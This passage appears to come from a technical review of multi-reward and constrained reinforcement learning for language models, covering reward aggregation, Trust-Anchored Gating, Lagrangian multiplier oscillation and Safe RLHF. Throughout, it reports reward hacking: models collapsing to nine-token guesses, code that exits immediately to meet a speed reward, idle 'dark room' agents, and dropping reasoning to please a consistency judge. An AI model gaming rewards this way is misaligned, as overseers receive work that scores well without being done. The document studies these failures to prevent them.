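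In *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, Wang (2026) tested the cancellation in agents that do household tasks in ALFWorld, a text simulation. The agents, built on Qwen3-4B, earned a reward of 10 for completing a task, plus a small reward whenever they got better at predicting what they would observe next. When the prediction reward was weighted at 0.1, 0.03 or 0.01, the success rate ended at 1% or lower, compared with 49.5% without that reward. The collapsed agents stayed where nothing surprising happened until time ran out, which let them predict their surroundings perfectly.

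Removing only the division by the standard deviation brought the success rate back to 51.6%. Keeping the division but discarding groups in which every attempt failed brought it to 39.6%. Most of these figures come from single runs, but the first comparison changed only one setting and produced a very large difference. The prediction reward did not improve success even without the division, since agents trained with neither reached 52.6%.

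### Bare guesses and programs that exit at once

In their mathematics experiments, Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B for 500 steps on hard problems, with a limit of 512 tokens per response. One auxiliary reward was 1 for a response under 200 tokens. The other was 1 for a negative final answer, although only about 5% of the correct answers were negative. The table shows pass@4, the share of 1,498 held-out problems for which at least one of four responses was correct.

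| Reward used in training | Brevity, 1.7B | Brevity, 4B | Negative answer, 1.7B | Negative answer, 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.140 | 0.076 | 0.140 | 0.076 |
| Correctness only | 0.481 | 0.634 | 0.481 | 0.634 |
| Equal sum | 0.138 | 0.220 | 0.026 | 0.041 |
| 0.9 correctness, 0.1 auxiliary | 0.202 | 0.213 | 0.040 | 0.616 |
| Smaller of the two rewards | 0.142 | 0.219 | 0.387 | 0.051 |
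| MO-GRPO | 0.151 | 0.217 | 0.033 | 0.021 |
| Trust-Anchored Gating | 0.453 | 0.581 | 0.494 | 0.632 |

With the equal sum and the brevity reward, both models' responses shrank to an average of nine tokens, enough to introduce an answer and guess a number. Qwen3-4B was right on 20.7% of single responses, barely below its pass@4, so it must have mostly repeated the same guess for each problem.

That 20.7% is still far above the model's initial 4.9%. Its responses originally averaged 497 tokens, so the 512-token limit probably cut many of them off before they reached an answer. Guessing immediately therefore improved both rewards at the start of training. A higher limit might have reduced the advantage of guessing, although it did not remove the problem in a larger model.

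When two rewards are each 1 or 0, taking the smaller is the same as multiplying them, which is how Zhao and colleagues combined accuracy with consistency. A short wrong answer gets no reward under this method, so the theorem does not cover it. But a long correct answer gets no reward either, and both models ended up guessing. Adding a KL penalty did not help. The models still collapsed with a coefficient of 0.01 and barely learned with a coefficient of 1.

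Another comparison suggests that recovery is hard. A Lagrangian method required at least half of the responses to be short, and lowered the weight on brevity whenever more than half were. The weight reached zero within about 20 steps of the models passing that mark, and training then continued on correctness alone. Qwen3-4B still finished at 0.222, with nine-token responses, presumably because its groups contained few worked solutions to reinforce by the time the weight reached zero. Li and colleagues did not try setting a minimum on correctness instead.

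The programming experiments followed the same pattern. A program earned the primary reward by passing every test and the auxiliary reward by running in under 60 milliseconds. A separate experiment lowered the limit to 3 milliseconds, which no correct program could meet. Training Qwen3-4B on correctness alone raised pass@4 from 0.459 to 0.593 on 185 held-out problems. Adding the 60-millisecond reward with equal weight lowered it to 0.350, and adding the 3-millisecond reward lowered it to 0.108. In the 3-millisecond experiment, 91% of programs exited almost immediately.

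*Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (Yuan, Fan and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar drift in Qwen3-4B-Instruct, trained on mathematics with equally weighted rewards for accuracy, format and length. In five training steps, the total reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973 out of a possible 3, while accuracy fell from 25.8% to 9.0%. Responses that were wrong but short and well formatted had come to dominate.

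### When a small weight, or no adjustment, was enough

A small weight clearly worked in one case in the table. With 10% of the weight on negative answers, Qwen3-4B reached 0.616, close to the 0.634 it reached when trained on correctness alone, and it gave negative answers about 4% of the time after either kind of training. On the smaller model, Li and colleagues tried five weights from 0.1 to 0.5, but all of them failed, and lower weights only delayed the collapse.

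Llama models did better with the brevity reward. Their training problems were easier for them, and they answered about half correctly before training. With a limit of 128 tokens and equal reward weights, the eight-billion-parameter Llama learned to reason within the limit and kept its accuracy between 55% and 62%, although training on correctness alone would have raised it to 77%. But good initial accuracy was not enough to prevent a collapse. When the auxiliary reward was for negative answers, the same model's accuracy fell to 6%.

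A model's size was not enough to prevent this either. With the brevity reward, the 30-billion-parameter Qwen3, limited to 4,096 tokens, fell to nine-token answers early in training, recovered, and then swung back and forth until the end of the run. It finished at 57.9% accuracy, compared with 70.8% when trained for correctness alone. With the negative-answer reward, its accuracy matched the correctness-only model's for most of the run before dropping to 4.4%, so a shorter run would have suggested that adding the rewards was safe.

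In Yuan and colleagues' experiments, average accuracy on three mathematics tests fell from 55.9% before training to 37.5% after training with equal weights on all the rewards. Giving accuracy twice the weight of each other reward brought the average up to only 45.9%. Their own method recalculates the weights during training, giving more weight to rewards that are lower than the others, fluctuating or making little progress. It reached 60.7%, but only 70% of responses were in the right format, compared with 94% under equal weights. With DeepSeek-Math-7B, however, training with equal weights raised accuracy from 8.5% to 15.9%, and the adaptive weights added less than three points.

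Changing weights can therefore work, at least when enough groups contain both right and wrong answers. The cancellation most directly suggests using a small auxiliary weight and not dividing by the standard deviation, which made the prediction reward harmless for Wang's agents. In the simplified setting, this combination would favour the primary action whenever the auxiliary-to-primary weight ratio was below $\rho$. Li and colleagues tested Dr. GRPO, which omits the division, but only with equal weights, and it collapsed.

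### Paying the auxiliary reward only for correct answers

Gating avoids the cancelled weight on problems the model cannot solve, because a group with no correct response receives no reward and produces no update. GDPO's developers gated their length reward this way, and *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioners' account of reinforcement learning, describes gating as the fix that worked for a search agent. The agent's answers could be partly right, so its auxiliary rewards increased with the answer's score instead of switching on at a threshold.

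Li and colleagues' version, Trust-Anchored Gating (TAG), calls the reward that controls the gate the anchor. If $R_{\text{anchor}}$ is the anchor's score and $\lambda_k$ is the weight on auxiliary reward $R_k$, the total is

$$R=R_{\text{anchor}}\,\frac{1+\sum_k\lambda_k R_k}{1+\sum_k\lambda_k}.$$

With one auxiliary reward and $\lambda=1$, a response gets 1 if it is correct and short, 0.5 if it is correct and long, and 0 if it is wrong. If the rewards were multiplied instead, a long correct response would get 0. Li and colleagues prove that, in the simplified setting, training with the first scheme leads to the primary action from any starting point, for any positive $\lambda$ and any $\rho$ above zero.

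TAG kept most of the accuracy and some of the brevity. Qwen3-4B's responses averaged 175 tokens, compared with 310 after training on correctness alone. Its pass@4 was about five points lower, and its accuracy on single responses fell from 50.3% to 43.8%. When the auxiliary reward was useless, as with negative answers, TAG performed about as well as correctness alone. It also preserved pass@4 in programming, where the 60-millisecond reward cut Qwen3-4B's average running time by about a tenth. Shorter responses came with a larger loss of accuracy in the Llama models, which reached 63% to 66% instead of 77%.

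The gate did not stop the models from writing short wrong answers. After TAG training, 38.6% of Qwen3-1.7B's responses were both short and wrong, compared with about 7% after training on correctness alone. TAG never rewarded such responses. The most likely explanation is that the model learned to be brief on problems it could solve and this carried over to problems it could not, since the same parameters produce both kinds of answer. The proof cannot account for this because it considers one prompt at a time. It also fixes the chance of getting both rewards at $\eta$, but Qwen3-4B's responses were both short and right nearly three times as often after TAG training as after correctness-only training.

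### Choosing which reward to trust

TAG includes a procedure for choosing the anchor when a developer does not know which reward deserves priority. It briefly trains a separate copy of the original model on each reward alone, for 300 steps in these experiments. It then samples responses from each trained model and measures how much more probable they are under that model than under the original, as an average log-ratio per token. The reward with the smallest average becomes the anchor. The rationale is that the original model almost never takes shortcuts, such as answering in nine tokens, so learning one changes it a lot.

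This rule picked correctness in every setting that Li and colleagues tested, because correctness moved the model less than the competing reward did. On Qwen3-4B, the brevity reward moved the model by 4.18 and correctness by 1.01. The closest result was 1.46 for negative answers and 0.52 for correctness. The direction of the comparison affects the result. When they measured responses sampled from the original model instead, brevity appeared to move Qwen3-4B less than correctness did, because the original model hardly ever produces the shortcut.

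Small movement is a doubtful sign of importance, though, because a model also moves little when it already earns the reward. In the simplified setting, the distance a model moves is the negative logarithm of how often it showed the rewarded behaviour at the start. If 90% of a model's responses were already consistent and 30% were right, the distances would be 0.11 for consistency and 1.20 for accuracy, so the procedure would choose consistency as the anchor. Wrong but consistent answers would then earn half the full reward. Li and colleagues acknowledge that small movement does not guarantee that a reward matches the true goal. An overseer who already knows that accuracy comes first can skip the procedure and gate on accuracy directly.

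TAG also assumes that there is a single primary goal. For an overseer who wants both accuracy and consistency, gating consistency on accuracy has an awkward consequence. In the earlier group of four responses to the curtain question, TAG with $\lambda=1$ would give these advantages:

| Response | TAG reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Right, matching reasoning | 1 | +1.51 |
| Right, contradictory reasoning | 0.5 | +0.30 |
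| Wrong, consistent | 0 | −0.90 |
| Wrong, contradictory | 0 | −0.90 |

Training would treat the two wrong responses the same, although only the consistent one lets a reader find the mistake. It would also slightly reinforce the response with the right answer and contradictory reasoning, whereas multiplying the rewards would discourage that response. A model that copied a true caption into its reasoning and answer would still pass the gate, and this shortcut appeared in Zhao and colleagues' combined run.

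*StructReward* (2026), which trains vision-language models, sets even stricter conditions for rewarding consistency. A correct answer earns a bonus of up to 0.75 for reasoning steps that match a reference. If the last step agrees with the answer, that bonus increases by 15%, so a consistent response with a correct answer but no matching steps gets no credit for consistency.

### Correct-only rewards can also collapse

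In *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested gated length rewards over longer training. They trained Qwen3-1.7B on mathematics problems for 1,200 steps, with 16 responses per prompt. A correct answer earned up to 0.3 extra reward for being short. In some runs, the length of wrong answers also affected the reward, with a weight of 0.01, 0.05 or 0.10. The table shows results on MATH-500.

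| Length weight on wrong answers | Final accuracy | Average length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 88.8% | 5,553 |
| 0, first seed | 84.4% | 2,255 |
| 0, second seed | 59.6% | 591 |
| 0.01 | 65.8% | 901 |
| 0.05 | 61.8% | 991 |
| 0.10 | 66.2% | 1,453 |

Every run with a length term on wrong answers collapsed, even at a weight of 0.01. The cancelled weight would explain this, because in a group with no correct answers a weight of 0.01 produces the same advantages as one of 0.10. Tiny differences in length then produce advantages as large as those for being right or wrong. These advantages are bounded, contrary to Lee and colleagues' claim that they grow without limit as the responses approach the same length. In their own example with two responses, the advantage is always 1 in size, and with 16 responses GRPO's formula cannot give more than about 3.9.

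The formula that Lee and colleagues print for these three runs penalises short wrong answers more than long ones, which is the opposite of what their explanation describes. If they trained with the formula as printed, the explanation fails for these runs. A separate run avoids this ambiguity because it subtracted an amount proportional to length from every response, right or wrong. It ended at 68.0% accuracy with 561 tokens.

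The correct-only runs show a more serious problem for gating. One of the two seeds collapsed and finished with the lowest accuracy in the table. Lee and colleagues attribute this to excessive shortening of correct answers, and the arithmetic supports their explanation. If all eight responses in a group are correct and two are short, TAG gives each short one an advantage of 1.73 for any positive $\lambda$, because the weight cancels again, this time on problems the model has mastered. *Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards* (2026) describes the same effect for a gate based on agreement with the majority answer, when every response agrees.

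For a capable model, groups of this kind are common. If every response had an 88.8% chance of being right, about 15% of groups of 16 would be entirely correct and almost none would be entirely wrong. Li and colleagues' results are also consistent with the cancellation, since Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy stayed between 25% and 28% as $\lambda$ varied from 0.25 to 4.

Across all their comparisons, Lee and colleagues count collapses for all eight rewards that varied with the length of wrong answers, and for one of the six others. But according to their own table, one of the eight, GRPO-LEAD, gives every wrong answer the same score of −1, so it is a correct-only reward that collapsed.

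The proposed remedy, ACOER, keeps the correct-only rule but measures length against a recent average for correct answers instead of a fixed maximum. It also raises the weight on brevity by 2% at a time, and cuts it by 5% whenever accuracy has dropped by more than two points over the last 100 steps. The model ended at 88.4% accuracy with 2,134 tokens, although accuracy on the hardest problems fell from 78.4% to 74.6%. This was one run, and the plain correct-only rule also survived on one of its two seeds. Lowering the brevity weight would have no effect in groups where every answer is correct, so the adjustment may protect the model less than its design suggests.

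### Easy rewards and badly measured ones

The rewards in Li and colleagues' experiments were easy to earn but accurately measured, since a program can check without error whether a response has fewer than 200 tokens. The models did become brief, and the harm came from how heavily brevity was weighted relative to correctness. Gating and weighting address that problem, but a badly measured reward needs a better check, because its score can rise while the property it stands for does not improve. Yuan and colleagues say that adjusting the weights does not validate the rewards.

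Umer, Mohsin and colleagues (2026) argue in *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* that when one learned score stands for the overall quality of a response, training exploits whichever aspect the score is most sensitive to, which need not be the easiest to improve. Their method uses a preference model to compare responses along three learned dimensions, and normalises each dimension separately. During training, it tracks how much the responses differ along each dimension. If the differences concentrate on one, the method reduces that dimension's weight and strengthens the KL penalty.

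Starting from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the method won 56.5% of comparisons with GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2.0, adjusted for response length. GRPO with a single learned score won 41.9%. With only one dimension, the method won 44.2%, so most of the gain came from keeping the dimensions separate. Removing the monitoring lowered the win rate by 3.7 points after three passes through the data and by 8.7 after five. GPT-4 Turbo also judged the comparisons, and it has its own biases. Umer and colleagues warn that separate normalisation amplifies any bias in the preference model, and that the method cannot recover a quality the preference model does not represent.

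A reasoning-consistency reward can be easy to earn and a poor measure of consistency. Adding the score from Zhao and colleagues' judge to accuracy with equal weight would reward a model for leaving out its reasoning, whether or not its answer was right. A correctness gate would withhold the consistency reward from wrong answers, but a model that gave the right answer with no reasoning would still earn the full reward.

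## Why can training with constraints oscillate?

Even well-chosen reward weights do not guarantee a minimum score on any property. An overseer can instead maximize accuracy while requiring robustness and consistency to stay above chosen levels. The training algorithm then adjusts the weights automatically, raising the weight on a property when its score is too low and lowering it once the score is high enough. These corrections tend to come late, so they can overshoot.

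### Turning thresholds into prices

Let $J_A(\pi)$, $J_R(\pi)$ and $J_C(\pi)$ be a policy's average scores for accuracy, robustness and consistency, and let $c_R$ and $c_C$ be the required minimums. The problem is

$$\max_\pi\; J_A(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_R(\pi)\ge c_R,\quad J_C(\pi)\ge c_C.$$

Lagrangian methods replace each threshold with an adjustable weight, the multiplier $\lambda$, which can never be negative:

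$$L(\pi,\lambda)=J_A(\pi)+\lambda_R\,(J_R(\pi)-c_R)+\lambda_C\,(J_C(\pi)-c_C).$$

We can picture an opponent who chooses the multipliers to make $L$ as small as possible. If the policy misses a threshold, the bracket for that threshold is negative, and the opponent can lower $L$ without limit by raising its multiplier. If the policy meets both thresholds, the opponent can do no better than set both multipliers to zero, which leaves $J_A$. The policy that does best against this opponent is therefore the most accurate one that meets both thresholds.

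In practice, the two sides take turns making small moves. In the version of GRPO that Lu and Jiang tested, each multiplier first changes according to the average score in the current batch, $\hat J_k$:

$$\lambda_k\leftarrow\max\big(0,\;\lambda_k+\eta\,(c_k-\hat J_k)\big),$$

where $\eta$ is the multiplier's step size. The policy then takes one step using the combined advantage $A_A+\lambda_R A_R+\lambda_C A_C$.

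In the Lagrangian above, setting the multiplier $\lambda_C$ to 0.5 makes one point of consistency count as much as half a point of accuracy. The right value is the rate at which the best achievable accuracy falls as the consistency threshold rises. If raising the threshold from 90% to 91% would lower that accuracy by half a point, the right value is about 0.5. If the model would meet the threshold even without the constraint, the right value is zero.

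Trainers using GRPO have to apply the multiplier $\lambda_R$ after normalisation, as Lu and Jiang did. Questions with false captions form their own groups, and if the only reward in these groups is for a right answer, normalising would cancel $\lambda_R$, as it cancelled small weights on brevity.

### The simplest oscillation

Let $x$ be the distance of a constrained score from its target, and $m$ the distance of its multiplier from equilibrium. A high multiplier pushes the score up, and a high score pushes the multiplier down. If both update at the same time with step size $h$, then

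$$x'=x+hm,\qquad m'=m-hx.$$

When these are squared and added, the cross terms cancel:

$$x'^2+m'^2=(1+h^2)(x^2+m^2).$$

Each step therefore increases the distance from equilibrium. At $h=0.1$ the squared distance grows by 1% per step, so the distance grows by a factor of about 1.64 over 100 steps. The table shows a score that starts ten points below its target, with the multiplier in matching units.

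| Step | Score relative to target | Multiplier relative to equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −10.0 | 0 |
| 16 | +0.3 | +10.8 |
| 32 | +11.7 | −0.6 |
| 47 | +0.4 | −12.6 |
| 63 | −13.7 | −0.1 |

The score reaches its target by step 16, but by then the multiplier is near its peak because it has been accumulating every earlier shortfall. The multiplier starts to fall only after the score has passed the target, so the score overshoots by a lot.

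If the multiplier update uses the new score $x'$ instead of the old one, the swings stay bounded but never die out. *A Variational Inequality Perspective on Generative Adversarial Networks* (2018) proves both results for a game of this form.

A KL penalty adds damping, because it pulls the policy back towards the reference. Near equilibrium, the score's update becomes

$$x'=x+h\,(m-\kappa x),$$

where $\kappa$ increases with the penalty's coefficient $\beta$. As long as $\kappa$ is below 2, each step multiplies the size of the swings by $\sqrt{1-h\kappa+h^2}$. They shrink only if $\kappa$ is larger than $h$. With $h=0.1$, a $\kappa$ of 0.5 reduces the swings to about 13% of their size in 100 steps, but with a $\kappa$ of 0.05 they still grow by 28%.

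*Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (Li, Ju and Shroff, 2026) gives an example in which a KL penalty is too weak to prevent oscillation. A policy chooses between two responses, one of which earns the main reward but may appear at most 30% of the time. The reference policy already produces that response 30% of the time, which is the best solution. With a KL penalty weight of $\beta=0.05$ and a step size of 0.6, standard updates still oscillated and failed to converge. Setting $\beta$ to zero, as Zhao and colleagues did, removes the penalty's damping altogether.

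### Delays, noise and conflicting thresholds

In practice, a policy needs many updates to respond to a change in the penalty, which adds to the delay. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes the resulting cycle in control tasks. The penalty is too weak at first, then overshoots, and the policy alternates between violating the constraint and being too cautious.

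Batch scores are also noisy. If a model is consistent in exactly 90% of its responses, its score on 128 independent responses has a standard error of 2.7 points. A multiplier that adds up these errors will drift randomly even if the policy stays the same. A GRPO batch of that size would usually be noisier, because it contains several responses to each prompt and these tend to resemble each other.

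Some thresholds can't be met however large the multiplier grows. A strict judge can be enough to cause this. Zhao and colleagues' judge wrongly flagged about 10% of consistent responses, so a perfectly consistent model would score only about 90%. If the threshold were 95%, the multiplier would keep rising until accuracy had little influence on training. If two thresholds are each achievable but conflict, both multipliers can keep rising as training shifts between meeting one threshold and meeting the other.

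Several multipliers can also interfere with each other even when every threshold is achievable. Lim and Yoo (2026) point out in *LOCU* that the gradients of different constraints may cancel, which weakens the correction, or reinforce each other, which can make the multipliers oscillate. Normalisation can also link the multipliers. Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026) show in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* that when GRPO adds the weighted rewards before normalising, each multiplier affects the standard deviation that divides all of them. This rescales every property equally within a group, but changes the balance between properties across a batch, because rewards are divided by a larger number in groups where the heavily weighted property varies.

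Girgis and colleagues saw the effect in a three-billion-parameter vision-language model trained to plan driving routes. They required 99% compliance on three safety measures, including staying within the drivable area and avoiding at-fault collisions. When they summed the rewards before normalising them, the multiplier for the drivable area rose almost to its maximum, but compliance missed the target. Compliance improved within about 1,000 steps when they normalised each reward separately.

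Around step 2,500 of that second run, the collision multiplier rose sharply because the model had become worse at avoiding collisions while learning to stay on the road. Girgis and colleagues interpret this as a useful shift of emphasis, but it could equally be the start of an oscillation. On the real scenes in the test, the final model stayed within the drivable area 92.8% of the time and avoided at-fault collisions 95.7% of the time, both short of 99%.

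They found a similar benefit in school mathematics, where they maximised brevity and made correctness a constraint. A seven-billion-parameter model answered 88.7% of problems correctly when they normalised the rewards separately, and 73.1% when they added the rewards before normalising.

### Oscillation in language models

The clearest report of oscillation caused by the multiplier in a language model is in *RedRFT* (Zheng, Ma and colleagues, 2025), which found that a badly chosen learning rate for the multiplier caused severe oscillation during fine-tuning. Other runs settled, such as the one described in *Leash* (2025), which trained a reasoning model to keep its responses near 4,000 tokens. The multiplier peaked at around step 150, then fell to almost zero by step 450 as the responses reached the target length.

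The multiplier also rose and then fell in a safety experiment in *Provably Efficient Direct Primal-Dual Optimization for Constrained Preference Learning* (2025). That run lasted only 20 steps, which is too short to tell whether the multiplier had finished adjusting or had completed only the first half of a slow oscillation.

Swings can also occur without such multipliers. The 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 in *Multi-Reward Hacking* swung back and forth under fixed, equal weights, and Ramesh and colleagues' task weights jumped from one task to another. None of these runs constrained robustness or reasoning consistency, so they only indirectly support the prediction that those properties would oscillate.

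### Slower multipliers and caps

One remedy is to give the multiplier a smaller step size than the policy, so that the policy has time to adjust to each change in the multiplier. In the damped example with $h=0.1$ and $\kappa=0.5$, the oscillations disappear if the multiplier's step size is at least 16 times smaller than the policy's. Several convergence proofs for constrained reinforcement learning also assume that the multiplier changes more slowly than the policy. However, the policy may then violate the constraint for a long time before the multiplier becomes large enough.

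However, updating the multiplier more slowly can also make oscillations larger. In Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, simulated robots had to reach goals while limiting their contact with hazards. Raising the multiplier's learning rate made the oscillations smaller and faster until they disappeared. But at the highest learning rates, noise made the multiplier jump between extremes, and the robots earned less reward.

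A cap limits how far a multiplier can overshoot, but if enforcing the constraint takes a multiplier above the cap, the policy will keep violating it. Girgis and colleagues used a softer limit: the weights on the main reward and all the constraints must be positive and add up to one. This keeps the total weight from growing, but raising the weight on one property lowers the weights on the rest.

Some methods also pull the multiplier towards zero, which damps the oscillation. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites two methods of this type whose final policies provably converge, one of them under a condition on the policy's gradients. However, the pull can leave the score permanently below its threshold. If the update is $\lambda\leftarrow\lambda+\eta(c-J-\tau\lambda)$, the multiplier stops changing when the shortfall $c-J$ equals $\tau\lambda$. With $\tau=0.05$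 and a required multiplier of 0.4, the score would settle two points below the threshold.

### PID control

The standard multiplier responds only to the running total of past shortfalls. Engineers call this integral control, and they usually combine it with two faster responses. Stooke and colleagues applied the combination, known as proportional-integral-derivative (PID) control, to the multiplier. For a minimum score, their rule becomes

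$$\lambda=\max(0,\;K_P\,s+K_I\,I+K_D\,d).$$

Here $s=c-J$ is the current shortfall, $I$ is the running total of shortfalls, which cannot go below zero, and $d$ is how much the score has fallen since the previous iteration, or zero if it has risen. The three $K$ values, called gains, set the strength of the response to each quantity.

The proportional term, $K_P s$, raises the constraint's weight as soon as the score drops below its target and lowers it as soon as the score recovers. In the simple example, it plays the same role as $\kappa$, so it damps the oscillations. Unlike a KL penalty, it has no effect when the score is exactly on target. The derivative term responds to a falling score before the score reaches the target, but it also amplifies noise.

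In the robot experiments, adding the proportional term removed most of the oscillation over a wide range of $K_I$ and kept rewards high. The derivative term prevented the initial overshoot. The accompanying analysis treats training as continuous, with exact gradients and an equality constraint. Its convergence result also requires enough damping in every direction, which nobody can assume for a neural network.

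Choosing the gains can be difficult. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) varied the derivative gain in two simulated driving tasks. In one, lowering it from 1 to 0.001 raised the rate of violations from 51% to nearly 100%. In the other, violations were about twice as large with a gain of 1 as with a gain of 0.1. The effect of the gains also depends on the scale of the reward. Stooke and colleagues found that multiplying the main reward by ten had the same effect as dividing every gain by ten, unless they rescaled the gradients to compensate.

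### Augmented Lagrangians

The augmented Lagrangian method gets a similar immediate response by adding a penalty proportional to the square of the shortfall. The policy then behaves as though the multiplier were

$$\max\big(0,\;\lambda+\rho\,(c-J)\big),$$

where $\rho$ sets the strength of the penalty. With $\lambda=0.4$ and $\rho=5$, the effective price is 0.7 if consistency is six points too low and 0.3 if it is two points above the threshold. The stored multiplier still changes slowly, but the policy no longer has to wait for it.

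The augmented Lagrangian method is closely related to PI control, which is PID control without the derivative term. *Dual Optimistic Ascent (PI Control) is the Augmented Lagrangian Method in Disguise* (2025) proves that the two are equivalent when the model takes one gradient step per multiplier update. The equivalence does not extend to other training schemes, for which the paper recommends using the augmented Lagrangian explicitly.

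Zhang and colleagues prove that the multipliers in their augmented method converge, and that any policy the updates converge to is optimal and meets every constraint. In the derivation, each round finds the best policy for the current multipliers, whereas a round of language model training moves the policy only slightly toward it. Their experiments used control tasks.

### Optimistic updates

Optimistic methods reduce the delay by predicting how the other variable will change next. A simple version replaces the current gradient, $g_t$, with $2g_t-g_{t-1}$, which assumes the latest change will continue. If both the score and the multiplier in the simple example update this way, the swings shrink to about 60% of their original size in 100 steps instead of growing to 1.64 times that size.

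Li, Ju and Shroff prove that an optimistic method has last-iterate convergence, meaning that the final policy itself approaches the solution. The distance shrinks by at least a constant factor per step, provided that the step sizes are suitable and three conditions hold:

- Some policy exceeds every threshold by a margin.
- The rewards are bounded.
- The reference policy gives every possible response a probability of at least some positive number, $p_{\min}$.

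This result covers exact updates over all possible policies. For a neural network, the proof also assumes that small changes in the parameters cause limited changes in the policy, and that each update is close to the exact one. It then guarantees only that the policy ends up in a region around the solution. The size of that region depends partly on $p_{\min}$. For a language model, $p_{\min}$ is extremely small because a total probability of one is divided among all possible responses, so the guarantee may be very loose.

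They also trained a seven-billion-parameter model to be helpful while keeping its average safety score above a threshold, with step sizes chosen to make the standard method unstable. The optimistic version finished with better helpfulness and safety scores. This shows that the optimistic version tolerates large steps, but not that it beats a well-tuned standard method. They applied the prediction only to the multiplier. In the simple example, the swings would then no longer grow noticeably, but they wouldn't shrink either.

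### Fixed penalties

Another approach avoids a moving multiplier altogether. Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, call their method CS-RLHF and designed it as an alternative to Safe RLHF, which adjusts a multiplier during training. They subtract a penalty with a fixed weight, and only when the average harm score is above its limit. For a minimum consistency score, the objective would be

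$$J_A(\pi)-\lambda\,\max(0,\;c_C-J_C(\pi)).$$

A short argument shows why this can work. The best policy that meets the threshold, $\pi^*$, pays no penalty. If $\hat\pi$ maximises the objective and has a shortfall of $s$, then

$$J_A(\hat\pi)-\lambda s\;\ge\;J_A(\pi^*).$$

So $\hat\pi$ is at least as accurate as $\pi^*$. Since accuracy lies between 0 and 1, the shortfall is also at most $1/\lambda$. To guarantee a shortfall of at most one percentage point, the weight $\lambda$ would have to be 100.

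Pandit and colleagues' theorem has the same form and requires a weight of at least $R_{\max}/\epsilon$, where $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible size of the reward and $\epsilon$ is the permitted violation. If rewards can be as low as $-R_{\max}$, the argument above needs twice that weight. The theorem also assumes that training finds the exact optimum. Pandit and colleagues used a moderate fixed weight in their experiments and did not calculate $R_{\max}$, so the guarantee does not cover the models they trained. Human evaluators preferred CS-RLHF's responses in about 60% of comparisons, but the method also used a new harm classifier, which could account for some of that preference.

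Fixing the penalty weight prevents oscillation in the multiplier, but the policy can still move back and forth across the threshold. The penalty's gradient applies at full strength as soon as the score falls below the threshold and drops to zero when the score recovers. A weight large enough for a tight guarantee makes these corrections larger, and noise in the batch score can trigger them at the wrong time.

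### Averages, final models and difficult prompts

Many guarantees for Lagrangian methods apply to an average over all the policies that training passes through. They can mean little for the final policy, as the two extreme policies in the earlier example show. Suppose the aim is to maximise accuracy with at least 65% consistency. The first policy is 90% accurate and 40% consistent, and the second is 40% accurate and 90% consistent.

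When the weight on the constraint is just below 1, the first policy has the higher total, so training selects it, even though it violates the constraint. The weight then rises above 1, and training switches to the second policy, whose accuracy is only 40%. If training spends equal time on each policy, the average is 65% on both properties, which satisfies the constraint. But each individual model fails badly on one property, and the overseer has to deploy one of them. Averaging the networks' parameters would not generally produce a model with the average behaviour.

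Fixing the multiplier at exactly 1 would not solve the problem, because the two policies would then score equally and nothing would favour the right mixture of them. *ReLOAD* (2023), an earlier optimistic method with last-iterate convergence, was compared with training that fixed the multipliers at their optimal values, which did not match its performance. Even the average does not always converge. In the simple two-variable example, *A Variational Inequality Perspective on Generative Adversarial Networks* proves that the average converges when the two variables are updated in turn, but diverges when they are updated simultaneously.

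A final policy that meets its thresholds can still do badly on particular prompts, because each score is an average. If a model correctly answers every question with a false caption but only 70% of those with a false opening, its average over equal numbers of both is 85%. This would meet a robustness threshold of 85%, so the multiplier would not rise.

*Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) calls a similar problem safety compensation. Suppose harm scores must average no more than zero. Nine very safe responses scoring −1 can offset one harmful response scoring 5, since the average is −0.4. Its remedy is to replace negative scores with zero before averaging. The average then becomes 0.5, and only a model with no harmful responses can satisfy the constraint.

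*Every Sample Counts* (2026) gives every training example its own constraint and multiplier, in supervised fine-tuning with an augmented Lagrangian. Each multiplier changes only when its example appears in a batch, so it responds with a longer delay than a single shared multiplier would. The penalty term compensates by responding immediately whenever the example appears.

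## Have constraints preserved each property?

Most evidence about constrained training of language models concerns properties other than robustness and reasoning consistency. Early projects limited harmful responses or stopped a reward from rising past the point where it was useful. *Faithful GRPO* later set a minimum score for consistency, so it provides the most direct evidence.

### Limiting harmful responses

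In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) trained Alpaca-7B, an early open chat model, to be as helpful as possible while limiting harm. They collected separate human labels for helpfulness and harm and trained a scoring model on each. The harm score was positive for harmful responses and negative for harmless ones. They wanted every response to score below zero, but that is hard to enforce with reinforcement learning, so they limited the average harm score and adjusted a multiplier on it during training.

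Human labellers judged 53.08% of the original model's responses harmful, compared with 2.45% after three rounds of training. They also found the final model more helpful than the original. The constraint was only part of the cause, because each round also brought new human labels, and later rounds added prompts that researchers had written to provoke harmful responses.

Comparing the adjusted multiplier with seven fixed weights on harm, from 0.01 to 100, better isolates the effect of adjusting it. Weights of 0.5 or less and of 5 or more improved one property at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 did better, but fell short of the adjusted multiplier. A finer search around 1 and 2 might have narrowed the gap. GPT-4 judged these comparisons.

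Later work has mostly tried to strengthen the guarantee. *Safe RLHF* limits only the average harm score, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) notes that *Safe RLHF* does not formally guarantee how likely the trained model is to meet even that limit. *Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) proves convergence for two related algorithms. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) requires every policy used during training to meet the limits, including those used only to collect feedback.

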